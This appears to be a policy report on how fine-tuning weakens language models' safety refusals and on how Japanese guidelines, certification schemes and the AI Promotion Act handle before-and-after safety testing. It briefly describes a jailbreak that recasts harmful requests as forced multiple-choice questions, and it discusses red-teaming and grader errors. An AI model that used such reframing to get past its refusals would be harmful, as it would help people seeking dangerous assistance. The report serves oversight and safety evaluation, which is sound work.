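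Fine-tuning can also make a model answer in a form that the grader can't interpret. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained models on multiple-choice science questions, which are answered with a single letter, and found that some of the models then answered harmful requests with a single letter too. Llama Guard, the grading model, marked many of these meaningless answers as unsafe. The recorded rate of harmful answers from Qwen3-8B rose from 6.8 to 35.8 per cent after this training, but much of that rise may be due to such grading errors.

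They suggest rewriting the test requests in the format of the model's real job, so that a model that picks codes for insurance claims would also have to pick codes in the safety test. This could reveal real failures that ordinary tests miss. As evidence, they cite Chen and colleagues (2026), who got past models' refusals by recasting harmful requests as forced multiple-choice questions.

Testers also disagree about what to count. SORRY-Bench's grader checks whether the model did what the user wanted, while Llama Guard checks whether the answer is harmful, and a model can comply with a harmful request in a harmless way. As the smallest Llama model was trained on Alpaca, Llama Guard recorded fewer harmful answers while SORRY-Bench's grader recorded more compliance. The choice of test questions can also reverse the result, as it did for Llama-3.1-8B after training on maths.

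The two studies come from largely the same group at Canada's National Research Council, but their results partly conflict. In 2025 the group found that further passes through the training data left models equally unsafe or made them worse. In 2026 it found that safety mostly recovered. The change of grader may be part of the reason. The test is still useful for finding large changes, since any sensible grader would probably detect a jump from 2 to 12 per cent. But a vendor that reports a change of one or two points, in either direction, has given little evidence that safety has changed.

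### Harms that the questions leave out

A test can find only the kinds of harm its questions cover. SORRY-Bench covers hate speech, help with crime, inappropriate topics such as fake news, and unqualified medical, legal or financial advice. An insurer might worry more about a model that tells callers they aren't insured when they are, or helps a clerk find a pretext for rejecting a valid claim. General question sets would probably miss both. Specialised sets exist for some fields, such as one for medicine that Fraser and colleagues mention, but a company in another field may have to write its own.

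Japanese companies also face a language problem, because Fraser and colleagues, like the later teams, tested only in English. A Tokyo vendor can start with the AnswerCarefully questions, and more Japanese tests may follow. In *生成AIの安全性ベンチマークをAll Japan/One Teamで構築するプロジェクト*, Sekine (2025) presented a project to build a Japanese safety benchmark for generative AI and invited others to join.

### What each party can see

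Anyone who wants to run a before-and-after test needs access to both models, and few of the parties have it.

| Party | What it can see | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Base developer, if the customer fine-tunes on its service | Training examples, both models, requests and answers | What the integrator does with the answers |
| Base developer, if the customer downloads the weights | The base model | The customised model, or whether there is one |
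| Vendor | Both models and the training examples | How people use the model after delivery |
| Integrator | The customised model in its finished product, and records of its use | How the vendor trained it, and sometimes what it started from |
| End user | Their own conversations | Everything else |
| Government testers and outside researchers | Public models, and whatever companies choose to show them | Models that vendors build privately for clients |

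A base developer that sells fine-tuning as a service can see how its models are being customised and can do a lot with that information. Fraser and colleagues repeated part of their experiment on GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, using the same two datasets, and the fine-tuned models were safer than the base model. In 2023, Qi and colleagues had found that fine-tuning made GPT-3.5 Turbo less safe. Fraser's team found a safety evaluation in the service's log and concluded that OpenAI had built safeguards into the process, though they couldn't tell whether these acted during the training or on the answers.

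Partway through the tests, OpenAI emailed the researchers to warn that it had flagged their account for political campaigning. The cause was almost certainly ten SORRY-Bench questions about promoting political beliefs, which the team then dropped. So OpenAI monitors what customised models produce, and this monitoring can flag safety tests. A vendor that plans to test a model on a developer's service may want to tell the developer first.

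None of this helps with a downloaded model. The vendor has to test it, and the test would expose the vendor's own mistake. Bad faith is probably a smaller problem than ignorance. Fraser and colleagues think most well-intentioned developers don't realise that they are releasing a model with weaker safeguards.

The integrator can find out more than it may think. It can test the finished product that users meet, including its instructions, documents and filters. If it knows which base model the vendor used, and that model is open-weight, it can also download the original and compare the two itself. A large insurer with its own engineers, like Sompo Japan, could do this. A small firm that bought an assistant for its call centre probably couldn't, but it could ask the vendor for the safety scores of both the original and customised models.

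Call-centre staff seldom ask for anything harmful, so a month of the integrator's records of real use might contain too few harmful requests to show whether the model has become less safe.

An end user who gets a harmful answer can't tell whether the model gives such answers rarely or often. The degraded insurance model is six times as likely as the original to give a harmful answer, but a user would have to know both rates to work that out. Also, someone who asked for help with a false injury claim and got it is unlikely to complain.

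Outside researchers have found degraded models on their own initiative, as the Japanese audit of public derivatives and Khan and colleagues' study of 100 models show. However, they can test only public models. The state can investigate a company under the AI Promotion Act, but officials would first need a reason to pick that company.

### J-AISI's guides and testing tool

The government's main source of advice on testing is the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI). According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the government set it up in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency. J-AISI's central document is a guide to evaluating AI safety, *AIセーフティに関する評価観点ガイド（第1.20版）* (2026). J-AISI revised the guide in July 2026 to cover AI agents, which are systems that plan and act with some independence.

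J-AISI lists a dozen aspects of safety in the guide, with examples of what to check under each. Under harmful output, it suggests entering test data on terrorism, cyberattacks or chemical weapons and checking that the system refuses or leaves the dangerous information out. It also suggests measuring a harmfulness score and checking that there is "no problem" with the result. It sets no threshold for the score, so a vendor whose model scored 12 per cent would have to decide for itself whether this was a problem.

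In the same guide, J-AISI says the purpose of evaluation is to confirm that safety has been maintained or improved. Taken literally, that requires comparing safety before and after a change. A careful vendor could work this out, but J-AISI's official summary, *AIセーフティに関する評価観点ガイド(第1.20版) 概要* (2026), doesn't spell it out. In the summary, J-AISI tells companies to test repeatedly, "within a reasonable range" and at suitable times, but leaves them to decide which times are suitable. It does not name fine-tuning as a time to test again.

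J-AISI expects companies to do most of the testing. The summary assigns it mainly to the managers responsible for developing or providing the system, and describes experts from outside the project or the company as "also effective". This makes sense because the people closest to the model have the best access to it. But it also means J-AISI is unlikely to learn of a failure unless a company chooses to report it.

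A separate guide covers red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers and try to get past a system's defences. J-AISI expanded it in March 2025 as *AIセーフティに関するレッドチーミング手法ガイド（第1.10版）* (2025). According to J-AISI's introduction to the guide, the new version works step by step through a real exercise on a system with document retrieval and includes the resulting documents. This is a good example for an integrator to follow, but it is less useful to a vendor who has altered a model's weights, because the vendor's problem is that harmful requests now succeed without any tricks.

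J-AISI has also made testing cheaper. It released an open-source evaluation tool in September 2025, according to its list of publications. Any company can download and run the tool, so a vendor could test both the original model and the customised one. A J-AISI task force (2026) has since reported on the wider testing environment. J-AISI's list also includes guides for healthcare and robotics, but none for finance or insurance.

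### A certificate for disclosure

In July 2026 Japan's cloud industry association, ASPIC, began certifying online services that use generative AI. It certified the first at the end of the month, bringing the total certified under all its schemes to 338. ASPIC (2026) counted more than 1,000 generative AI services on offer or in preparation in Japan and abroad, and said that customers find it extremely hard to tell which are safe. ASPIC's certificates may influence what customers buy. In a 2023 survey that ASPIC cites, about 44 per cent of users of online software treated its existing certificates as a condition of purchase or took them into account.

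ASPIC explains in its outline of the scheme, *生成AI利用クラウドサービス（ASP・SaaS）の安全・信頼性に係る情報開示認定制度* (2026), that it certifies whether a company properly discloses information about safety and reliability, not how safe the service is. Reviewers work mainly from documents, though they may ask to visit the company. The company under review pays 209,000 yen for the certificate, which lasts two years.

ASPIC's *生成AI利用クラウドサービス（ASP・SaaS)の安全・信頼性に係る情報開示指針（第1.0版）* (2026) lists all 118 items. Much of the list comes from older rules for cloud services. An applicant must state whether the building that houses its servers has lightning protection, but it doesn't have to state whether anyone has tried to attack its AI.

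Some items concern customisation. Applicants must describe any data they use for further training and how they collect it. They must also have measures that make the model more accurate and more resistant to improper instructions, and ASPIC rejects applicants that have none. It gives fine-tuning as an example of such a measure, which is reasonable if the training data include refusals. But none of the 118 items addresses the risk that fine-tuning might make a model less safe, and none calls for safety scores from before and after.

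The list could still help a customer find out which base model a service uses, which is otherwise difficult. Someone who has a model's weights can compare them with those of published models. A customer who uses the model over the internet sees only its answers, and asking it which model it is is unreliable because fine-tuning can change that answer too.

ASPIC requires every applicant to answer a question about the base model, but according to its application guide, applicants can decline to disclose the model if they give a reason. Those that use a model through a large cloud platform need to give only its name and main version, not the detailed revision. Those that run a model on their own servers, as they might with a fine-tuned open-weight model, have to give its name and version only "if disclosure is possible". A proper before-and-after test needs the exact version, because developers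 sometimes change a model's safeguards between revisions.

Certification lasts two years. During that time, a company must tell ASPIC promptly when something in its application changes, but it could retrain its model every month without changing any of its answers on the form. A J-AISI working group on conformity assessment (2026) has warned more generally that conventional certification may not cope with products that keep changing.

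The scheme would not cover the vendor in the invented example. ASPIC certifies services that a company has already launched and provides over a network, whereas this vendor fine-tunes a model and hands it to the insurer.

Many of these gaps would take little work to close. ASPIC plans to update the list as the technology changes, and hopes that the communications ministry will eventually adopt it as official guidance. It could add an item for companies to report the rate of harmful answers from the base model and from the customised one, and to name the question set used. Customers could then compare the rates without ASPIC having to judge whether they were good enough, and a company that had never run the test would have to admit it.

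### Incident reports

If nobody tests a model, people may still discover its failures when they cause trouble. ASPIC requires certified companies to notify it quickly of service outages, leaks of personal or corporate information, and other emergencies that could damage a service's safety or reliability. ASPIC can withdraw the certificate of a company that fails to do so without good reason. The outline defines an outage and specifies when short notice of maintenance counts as an emergency. It does not specify whether a run of harmful answers would count, so the company has to decide.

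The ministries may say more about reporting in the next version of the Guidelines, which they aim to publish in late March 2027. 日本時事新聞's *AI事業者ガイドライン、来年3月に更新版 AIエージェントの権限や停止の対策を体系化* (2026) reports that officials presented a draft to an expert panel on 30 October. The draft, which is still under discussion, lists incident reporting among the matters that need more attention when several AI agents work together.

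Even a good reporting system would be slow to reveal the kind of damage that fine-tuning does. Suppose the insurer's software receives 50 harmful requests a month, and someone reports one in ten of the harmful answers. The original model would produce about one report every ten months, and the degraded model about one every seven weeks. It could take most of a year to be confident that something had changed, and even then the cause might be heavier use of the software. Reports are much better at revealing failures that nobody thought to test for. If the archive included calls in which clerks misled customers about their cover, and the model had learned to do the same, the first sign might well be a policyholder's complaint.

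## What Japan's guidelines ask of a company that customises a model

A vendor that fine-tunes a model can test its safeguards before and after in an afternoon, but the vendor first has to know that fine-tuning can weaken them. In Japan, the obvious place to learn this is the AI Guidelines for Business, which the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) revise about once a year. Version 1.2, from March 2026, is clear that such a vendor counts as a developer and fairly clear about what the vendor should record and pass on, but it is much vaguer about checking whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

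### Agile governance

The Guidelines are based on agile governance, an approach METI developed in its Governance Innovation reports of 2020 to 2022. Under this approach, the government sets goals, companies choose how to meet them, and both revise their approach as they learn. The ministries argue that society now changes too fast for rules and procedures to stay as first written, and that the goals themselves have to keep changing too.

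For a company, the cycle in the Guidelines has five steps:

1. Analyse the benefits and risks of the AI system over its whole life, and how far the public accepts such systems.
2. Decide whether to go ahead and, if so, set goals, for example in a written AI policy.
3. Design a management system (the people and procedures that will meet those goals).
4. Operate it, and tell outsiders about the goals and the progress towards them.
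5. Evaluate whether the management system works, and improve it.

The company then revisits the risk analysis as circumstances change. In the invented insurance example, the Tokyo vendor would list weakened safeguards as a risk and set a goal that the fine-tuned model help with harmful requests no more often than the base model. It would assign an engineer to test this before delivery. The test would show the rise from 2 to 12 in 100, the vendor would repair the model, and it would probably test earlier on the next project.

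So the cycle can catch the damage if the company lists weakened safeguards as a risk at the start. The later steps are unlikely to add that risk. The evaluation step concerns the management system, and a company could conclude that its system works well without testing any models. The ministries also tell companies to repeat the risk analysis when the external environment changes, such as when new regulations appear, but fine-tuning is a change the company makes itself.

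The ministries update the Guidelines in a similar cycle. They issued version 1.0 in April 2024, a minor update that November, version 1.1 in March 2025 and version 1.2 a year later. Shiho Nagano, a METI official, said in *AIガバナンス関連施策の最新動向* (2025) that updates come about once or twice a year, with no fixed schedule. For version 1.2, the ministries drew on the opinions of their expert panels, a survey of companies, and research into how governments and companies manage AI, according to their summary *AI事業者ガイドラインの令和７年度更新内容* (2026). These are good ways to find out what confuses companies, but they are poor at detecting that fine-tuned models are becoming less safe, because a company that never tests its models has nothing to report.

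### How well the case for it fits fine-tuning

The ministries' main argument is that law cannot keep up with AI, and research on fine-tuning partly supports this. A 2023 law requiring vendors to mix refusals into their training data would have committed them to a method that now looks inferior to adding refusals afterwards. But researchers used the before-and-after test in 2023 and still use it in 2026. The argument is therefore stronger against a law that prescribes remedies than against one that prescribes a test.

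Voluntary guidance can also become outdated. Qi and colleagues published their results on fine-tuning six months before version 1.0 of the Guidelines, but the ministries did not state explicitly until version 1.2 that the developer's role includes fine-tuning.

Supporters of agile governance can also argue that companies know their own systems better than officials do. A vendor does have better access to its model, but that only helps if it runs the test. Until then, the government lacks the information because nobody has it, not because the company is withholding it.

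Another objection to penalties is that they may discourage disclosure. A vendor facing a fine for delivering a model that complied with 12 in 100 harmful requests might avoid testing or keep the result quiet. This objection is serious when outsiders can't see the model. However, the ministries rely on the threat of losing business instead of fines, and that threat has much the same effect, because a vendor that reports a bad score may lose the contract to a competitor that never tested. The objection also applies mainly to penalties for bad results, since a penalty for failing to test would give vendors a reason to test.

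The strongest argument for voluntary guidelines is that they let companies take precautions in proportion to the risk. The ministries ask each company to do this, and to take account of its own resources. A model that sorts a manufacturer's spare-parts records needs less scrutiny than one that helps tell policyholders whether they are insured, but a detailed rule might treat both alike. However, a company can't judge which precautions are proportionate without some idea of how much riskier customisation has made its model.

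### Which role a fine-tuning vendor has

The ministries sort companies into three roles. AI developers build models and systems, AI providers build these into products or services and supply them to others, and AI business users use them in their work. A company can have more than one role.

Under Japan's guidelines, a vendor that fine-tunes a model is an AI developer. In version 1.2, the ministries added post-training to the definition of a developer's work and gave fine-tuning for a specific operation as an example. Post-training means any adjustment of a model's weights after its initial training. Without this addition, a vendor might easily have assumed that "developer" meant only the companies that build the original models, such as Alibaba or Meta. The law firm Oh-Ebashi (2026) explains that a company that fine-tunes a model and provides the resulting system is both a developer and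 a provider.

The appendix to the Guidelines, MIC and METI's *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.2版）別添（付属資料）* (2026), gives an example close to the insurer's case. A manufacturer, company E, has a chatbot that answers questions from its manuals, fault records and maintenance history. Company F developed the underlying language model, which was then fine-tuned on E's documents. The ministries list F's model department and E's solutions department as developers. E's solutions department is also the provider, and E's information systems department is the business user. Company E therefore has all three roles and three sets of recommendations to read.

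By the same logic, the insurer in the invented example is both a provider, because it builds the model into software, and a business user, because its own staff use that software. If it fine-tuned the model again, as Ricoh expects Sompo Japan to do with its model, it would also become a developer. Writing instructions for the model would presumably not make the insurer a developer. Oh-Ebashi notes that guiding a model through its input doesn't count as training under the new definition, because the weights stay the same.

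The ministries say in a footnote that providers and business users should also make efforts to ensure safety if they adjust or retrain a model. This is probably the most relevant sentence in the Guidelines for a company that customises models, and it applies even if the company misjudges its role. The footnote does not explain what those efforts should be.

### Whether anyone has to test the model

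No passage in the main part of the Guidelines specifically tells a company to test a model's safety after fine-tuning it. Several come close.

The ministries mention post-training by name once in their list of recommendations for developers. They advise developers to choose a suitable base model and to check, for example, whether its licence allows commercial use, what data it was originally trained on, and whether it is authentic. The authenticity check could protect a vendor from a model that someone has tampered with, but the advice concerns the model before the vendor changes it.

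The ministries are more specific about bias. Developers should train on representative data and check their systems for unfair bias, and providers should regularly evaluate a model's inputs and outputs to see whether bias has appeared. Providers that find bias should encourage the developer to re-evaluate the model. A similar pair of recommendations about harmful requests would cover most of what the insurer and its vendor need.

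The general safety principle is broad enough to include such a test. Under it, every company should analyse risks appropriately, make sure the system meets its requirements, and maintain its performance in varied circumstances. A vendor that already knew about safety degradation could reasonably conclude that it had to test for it, but one that didn't know could read "performance" as accuracy on insurance questions, which is what it had measured. The flow chart in MIC and METI's *Outline of “AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2”* (2026) somewhat encourages that reading because it describes verifying a model as checking its usefulness through trials, although a later step covers verifying the function and social impact of the whole system.

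The ministries also warn developers that a model's performance and output quality may change significantly once people start using it. They ask developers to keep records for later checks and take steps to maintain quality. However, the insurer's model changed before anyone used it.

The clearest text on testing in the Guidelines comes from a code of conduct that the G7 countries agreed in 2023. Under the code, developers should test a system at several points in its life, particularly before release, using both internal and independent outside testers, and should publish details of their safety evaluations for every significant new release. These measures would suit the vendor's case well, but the code is for developers of "advanced AI systems", defined as the most advanced ones, and an eight-billion-weight model fine-tuned for a call centre hardly qualifies. The ministries do ask all companies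 to apply the broader principles behind the code where "relevant and appropriate", but the vendor again decides when that is.

The code mentions fine-tuning only as a possible way to stop a system from revealing confidential data. It doesn't cover the damage that fine-tuning can do.

### What has to pass along the chain

The ministries give more detailed guidance on sharing information. They ask developers to tell the companies that rely on their systems about safety mechanisms, foreseeable risks, intended uses, the causes of any failures, and the details of updates and the reasons for them. Under the principles for all companies, the information should also cover the underlying model and the training and evaluation methods. Companies should be able to trace data and decisions forwards and backwards through the chain, as far as is reasonable and technically possible.

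An insurer that received all this would know which base model the vendor had used and how the vendor had tested the result. If the vendor listed only accuracy tests, a good engineer at the insurer might notice that safety tests were missing and ask for safety scores, but an insurer without such an engineer would file the document without asking. The ministries also allow for trade secrets, and say that a developer who documents its work need not disclose every document.

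The vendor also can't pass on a safety score that it never measured. The original developer of an open-weight model can publish warnings and updates, but it can't send them to a vendor it doesn't know about.

Information should also pass up the chain. Providers should ask developers to develop systems properly and tell them what needs explaining, and business users should tell providers when conditions change. On this basis, the insurer could ask the vendor for a before-and-after comparison, although the ministries don't suggest that request.

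A contract could turn the request into an obligation. The ministries advise companies to settle who is responsible for what through contracts or voluntary commitments. MIC and METI's *Outline of “AI Guidelines for Business Appendix Ver1.2”* (2026) treats customisation as one of three main types of AI contract, alongside using a general-purpose service and developing a new system. It recommends considering new types of risk and objective evidence when drafting a contract. The insurer could require the vendor to supply both models' safety scores before the final invoice is paid. This may be the most practical route the Guidelines offer, though the insurer still has to know what to ask for.

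### The insurance example, step by step

The table applies the main part of the Guidelines to the invented example. The last column gives a judgement on whether a willing company with no special knowledge of AI safety would know what to do.

| Step | What the ministries ask for | Clear enough to act on? |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor chooses a base model | Check its licence, training data, technical requirements and authenticity | Yes |
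| Vendor prepares the call transcripts | Handle personal data lawfully, control access, look for bias | Yes |
| Vendor fine-tunes the model | Keep records that allow later checks | Yes |
| Vendor checks the result | Check for unfair bias, analyse risks, ensure safety | Yes for bias, no for harmful requests |
| Vendor delivers the model | Explain its safety mechanisms, foreseeable risks, base model and evaluation methods | Mostly, but the vendor can report only what it has measured |
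| Insurer builds it into software | Keep to the vendor's intended uses, compare its own conditions with those the vendor expected, limit improper output | Partly, with no mention of comparing it with the base model |
| Call-centre staff use it | Follow the instructions, check that it works as specified | Yes, but this is unlikely to reveal the damage |
| Vendor retrains it on new transcripts | Tell the insurer what changed and why | Yes for the notice, no for a new safety test |

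A conscientious vendor could follow every clear instruction in the table and still deliver a model that complies with 12 in 100 harmful requests. The general principles do offer a reason to test the model, but vendors that don't already understand the problem, who are the ones that need the advice, may not see it.

In their outline of the appendix, the ministries sort the risks of AI under 21 headings, from false answers to energy use. None of the headings refers to safeguards that weaken during customisation, though the ministries say the list isn't complete. The appendix does warn about fine-tuning done with malicious intent, but a vendor with good intentions would probably not think the warning applies to it.

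The ministries leave practical methods to the appendix, so the main part may not be the best place for a detailed test procedure. The appendix runs to more than 190 pages, with separate chapters of methods and further reading for developers, providers and business users. The ministries describe its methods as examples and don't expect any company to follow them all. They also supply a checklist, which summarises the main part, and a worksheet that each company can adapt.

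The main part of the guidelines could still point companies to the test, with one more sentence in the item on choosing a base model. That item already applies to companies that customise models, shortly before they begin training. The new sentence would tell them to compare the model's answers to harmful requests before and after training and to pass on both results. This would address the most serious part of the problem.

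### The guidelines issued under the AI Promotion Act

The Japanese government's AI Strategic Headquarters adopted another set of AI guidelines on 19 December 2025, according to Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*. Article 13 of the AI Promotion Act provides for these guidelines, which cover the appropriate research, development and use of AI. They are meant to encourage voluntary efforts by everyone involved with AI, whereas the ministries' Guidelines address only organisations that develop, provide or use it in their work.

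One Asia Lawyers says the two documents fill gaps in the Act, and warns companies that the lack of binding rules does not mean they need do nothing. For the Tokyo vendor, the advantage of the Act's guidelines is their basis in law, while the ministries' Guidelines are useful because they sort their advice by role. Neither document carries a penalty. The government may change this arrangement soon, because in July 2026 the cabinet adopted a second basic plan that commits it to continually reviewing the whole system, including the Act.

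### How many companies use the Guidelines

In October and November 2025, a survey asked member companies of five industry associations, including the Japan Deep Learning Association, about the Guidelines. 日本時事新聞 reports that 81 per cent knew of them and 46 per cent used them, up from 79 and 40 per cent a year earlier. If every company that used the Guidelines also knew of them, about 57 per cent of those aware of them used them, up from 51 per cent the year before.

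These are respectable figures for a voluntary document less than two years old. The law firm Kitahama Partners, in *The “AI Guidelines for Business (Ver1.2)” for fiscal year 2025 were published* (2026), says the Guidelines increasingly function as a de facto standard in Japan. But companies that belong to a deep learning association are surely more likely than other companies to have heard of guidelines on AI. The survey covered only members of the five associations, and a vendor with twenty employees could easily belong to none of them, so the survey provides little evidence about small customisers.

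The newspaper doesn't report how the survey defined "used", which could mean anything from consulting the Guidelines once while drafting a company policy to completing the worksheet for every project. Two organisations described their own use to the ministries' expert panel in October 2026. LINE Yahoo, the internet company, refers to the Guidelines when it turns abstract policies into internal rules. ASPIC, the cloud industry association, drew on them to design its certificate for generative AI services, but the certificate doesn't require before-and-after safety scores. So a higher rate of use wouldn't necessarily mean that more vendors test their models.

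The ministries are trying to reach more companies. For the 2026 survey, which began on 7 October, they approached 14 organisations under MIC, 18 under METI, and local governments. They have also drafted a handbook for beginners and released a chatbot, which Oh-Ebashi describes as a first place to ask questions. Users select a role and a topic, or type a question, and the chatbot shows the relevant part of the Guidelines. This could help a small vendor discover that it counts as a developer, but whether the vendor also learns that it should test its model depends on the chatbot's source text.

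### The revision planned for March 2027

The draft of the version due in March 2027 deals mainly with AI agents and AI-controlled machines such as robots. 日本時事新聞 quotes officials as saying that version 1.2's advice on agents was basic and lacked a systematic structure because they had simply added it to older text.

Their solution is a table that divides each precaution among the three roles. To limit an agent's powers, for example, developers would restrict the data the model can consult, providers would minimise the agent's access to tools, and business users would check regularly that the agent hadn't exceeded its permissions. To deal with abnormal behaviour, developers would build in an automatic cut-off, providers would monitor the whole service, and business users would have a procedure for stopping it. The table has six groups of precautions, including one on the soundness of the information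 an AI system learns or remembers.

Fine-tuning would fit this format well. The original developer could publish the base model's safety scores and the test questions. The vendor could repeat the test on the fine-tuned model and pass on both results. The integrator could ask for those results and test the finished product. None of the six groups, as the newspaper describes them, is about safeguards that weaken during fine-tuning, but there is still time to add this. Officials also gave the panel a separate proposal on risks, which they haven't published, and a new working group is studying the subject.

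The table also shows how quickly agile governance moves. Kitahama Partners date the spread of AI agents to 2025. The ministries defined agents in March 2026 and, if they keep to their schedule, will set out each role's precautions a year later. This is probably faster than legislation, but it still leaves companies without detailed advice for a year or two after a technology becomes common.

Officials also want to make the Guidelines easier to use. They plan to shorten the seven-page preface, which they admit makes the document harder to read. They will move the 11 case studies into a separate volume and add examples from smaller companies and companies that only use AI, because the current examples are mostly from technology companies. 日本時事新聞 doubts that small companies and local governments could carry out everything in the draft table. The tasks for business users alone include reviewing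 activity logs, checking permissions, writing procedures for escalating problems and training staff, which seems to assume a large company's IT department. Putting 100 harmful requests to two models would be less work than most of these tasks.

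## What the Japanese state can do when a company does not cooperate

Suppose a government official hears that the vendor in the insurance example never tested its model's safeguards, and writes to ask whether this is true. The ministries' Guidelines give the official no way to make the vendor answer. The AI Promotion Act legally requires companies to cooperate with the state, but a vendor that ignores the letter faces no penalty. In November 2026 the government proposed stronger powers for the most capable AI, but as outlined, they would probably not apply to this vendor.

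### The duty to cooperate

Article 7 of the Act covers any company that develops or provides products or services using AI, uses AI in its business, or intends to do any of these, so it applies to both the vendor and the insurer. Under the official English translation, *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology* (Japanese Law Translation, 2025), these companies "must cooperate" with measures taken by national and local government, while universities and ordinary citizens need only "endeavor" to. In notes prepared for the Cabinet Legislation Bureau in January 2025, the Cabinet Office justified the wording on the grounds that businesses play a very important role in bringing research into society. Article 7 also asks companies to try to use AI actively, which reflects the Act's main purpose.

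The duty probably extends to foreign companies. White & Case's *Japan's first AI legislation becomes law* notes that the Act sets no clear territorial limit, and One Asia Lawyers cite a minister who told parliament in April 2025 that it applies to overseas businesses dealing with Japanese companies or citizens. An official could therefore also write to the American or Chinese developer of the base model.

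Under Article 16, the state collects information on trends in AI and analyses cases in which someone has infringed people's rights by developing or using AI for wrongful purposes or by inappropriate methods. It then gives guidance, advice or information, or takes "other necessary measures". This approach follows a February 2025 report by the government's expert bodies, the AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会, which recommended that the state investigate and advise. One Asia Lawyers point out that the state "is to" take these measures, which is stronger than "may". The wording obliges officials to act on what they find, but not to look into any particular company.

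Careless fine-tuning might well count as an inappropriate method. One example in the Cabinet Office's notes is a developer that trains on a pirate website and neglects to stop the model from producing close copies of existing works. A vendor that neglects to check whether its model still refuses to help with fraud has made a similar omission. But the passage on analysing cases covers only those in which somebody's rights have already been harmed. Before anyone has used the insurer's model to do harm, officials would have to rely on their general power to collect information and conduct studies, which is broad but does not let them compel an answer.

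The prime minister's AI Strategic Headquarters, which includes every cabinet minister, can also request cooperation from any person or company under Article 25(2) if it finds this "particularly necessary". Such a request is probably harder to ignore than one from a junior official, but the Act sets no penalty for ignoring it either.

### Whether officials can name the company

Jiji Press reported in January 2025 that the government planned to give itself the power to publish the names of businesses in malicious cases, such as those involving crime or human rights violations, but not to introduce penalties or improvement orders. The Act as passed has no penalties, no improvement orders and no clause on naming businesses.

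Lawyers differ on whether the government may publish the name of a company that does not cooperate. Chambers lists this among the things the government may do when it considers it necessary. One Asia Lawyers are more cautious and mention the possibility only as something the press has reported. The Act's text supports the cautious reading. Officials would have to argue that naming a company was one of the "other necessary measures", or that it provided information to the "other people" whom Article 16 mentions alongside businesses. That argument is reasonable when the public needs a warning about a dangerous service, but weaker when the purpose is to punish a company for not answering a letter. The company could object that the government had planned an express power to publish names only for malicious cases, and that the Act does not include even that power.

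When parliament passed the Act, committees of both houses adopted resolutions asking the government to protect the trade secrets of companies under investigation and not to impose excessive burdens or disclosure demands on them. The resolutions also asked the government to consider regulation if new risks emerged that existing laws and guidelines could not handle.

### How officials have used Article 16

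In January 2026 the government opened an inquiry into sexual deepfakes that people had made with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Article 16 suits such a case because there are victims whose rights were infringed, and the deepfakes themselves are evidence. Officials can therefore tell that something is wrong without access to the model. Weakened safeguards in a call-centre assistant do not produce this kind of evidence.

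In July 2026 the cabinet promised in its second basic plan on AI to use Article 16 more nimbly, according to One Asia Lawyers. In an outline dated 18 November, a government working group described the article's limits, writing that some businesses had not cooperated with the state's investigations under it. The outline does not identify the businesses or the investigations, as 日本時事新聞 reports in *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る* (2026), so it does not link the remark to Grok.

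The government kept the companies anonymous even in a public document arguing that the state needs stronger powers, where it had every reason to give examples. It may have had good reasons, such as a dispute about what the companies had been obliged to hand over. But a company deciding whether to answer an official's letter will notice that others refused and were not publicly named, which could weaken naming as a sanction.

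### The working group's proposal

The Cabinet Office's working group on the legal system first met on 28 October 2026. George Shishido, a law professor at the University of Tokyo, chairs the seven-member group. One member, Yosuke Okada, runs ABEJA, which fine-tunes Alibaba's models for Japanese use, so the group has experience of customisation.

In the minutes, which do not name the speakers, members said that Article 16 worked in some areas but not others, and that it might be time to make some disclosures compulsory. They asked whether officials could demand a report when harm was only a possibility. They also pointed out that industry-specific laws mostly apply close to the point of use, which leaves the development and testing of models without rules. According to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026), others warned against using an AI law to address every problem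 with AI, and said that companies would become timid if they could not tell whether a law covered them.

On 11 November the group's officials presented a grid that divided AI systems into those above and below a certain level of capability, and risks into a few specific ones and all others. They marked only one of the four squares, specific risks from highly capable AI, as strongly needing binding rules. Existing laws and guidelines would continue to govern everything else.

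The outline followed a week later. It proposed that the law include a duty to take safety measures, a duty to report, powers to recommend and to order, penalties, and a larger role for J-AISI. The table compares these powers with the current ones.

| What officials want to do | Under the Act today | Under the November outline, for highly capable AI |
|---|---|---|
| Get information from a company | Ask for it, with no penalty for refusal | Demand a report, with a penalty for refusal |
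| Hear about serious harm | Wait for complaints, news or a voluntary report | Providers must report it |
| Have a fault corrected | Give guidance and advice | Recommend a correction, then order it |
| Punish the original carelessness | No power | No power |
| Name the company | Not mentioned in the Act | Not among the proposed items |

A second outline came on 27 November. Jiji Press (2026), in *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties*, reports that providers of advanced AI would have to take measures to prevent cyberattacks, and that the government apparently had OpenAI and Anthropic in mind. The government plans to finish the bill early and submit it to parliament. On 29 November, the Chinese technology site IT之家 relayed more detail from the Kyodo news agency. Providers would have to make their AI refuse questions on topics such as how to carry out cyberattacks or make biological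 weapons, and prevent it from taking unintended actions, such as breaking into another company's servers.

The law imposes a duty to make AI refuse certain questions, but fine-tuning tends to weaken refusals. A developer could release a model that fully complies with the law, and customised copies of it could still answer the questions the original refuses.

### Penalties for defiance

The working group rejected direct penalties for what a company does or fails to do when developing or using AI. It preferred what it called indirect penalties, which apply when a company defies the state. According to Kyodo, officials first recommend a correction, then order it if the company ignores the recommendation, and penalise the company if it still refuses. Kyodo had earlier reported, according to IT之家, that the aim was to deal with malicious companies that refuse to talk to the government.

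It is unclear whether a provider that kept quiet about a serious incident would face a penalty at once or only after officials had found out and asked. The group's list of contents for the law includes penalties for breaching the reporting duty, which covers telling the state about serious harm without being asked. Elsewhere in the outline, however, the group mentions only companies that ignore a request or a recommendation.

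Indirect penalties give providers less reason to hide test results or avoid testing, because a provider that admits a weakness can expect a recommendation instead of a fine. They are also easier to apply to AI, since nobody can yet specify its proper safeguards in detail.

But a company that carelessly skips its safety tests, and intends to obey if officials write to it, risks almost nothing under the proposed law. It would be penalised only if officials noticed the problem and it then defied them. At the first meeting, a member raised the possibility of direct penalties and emergency orders where public safety was at stake, but the outline of 18 November does not include direct penalties.

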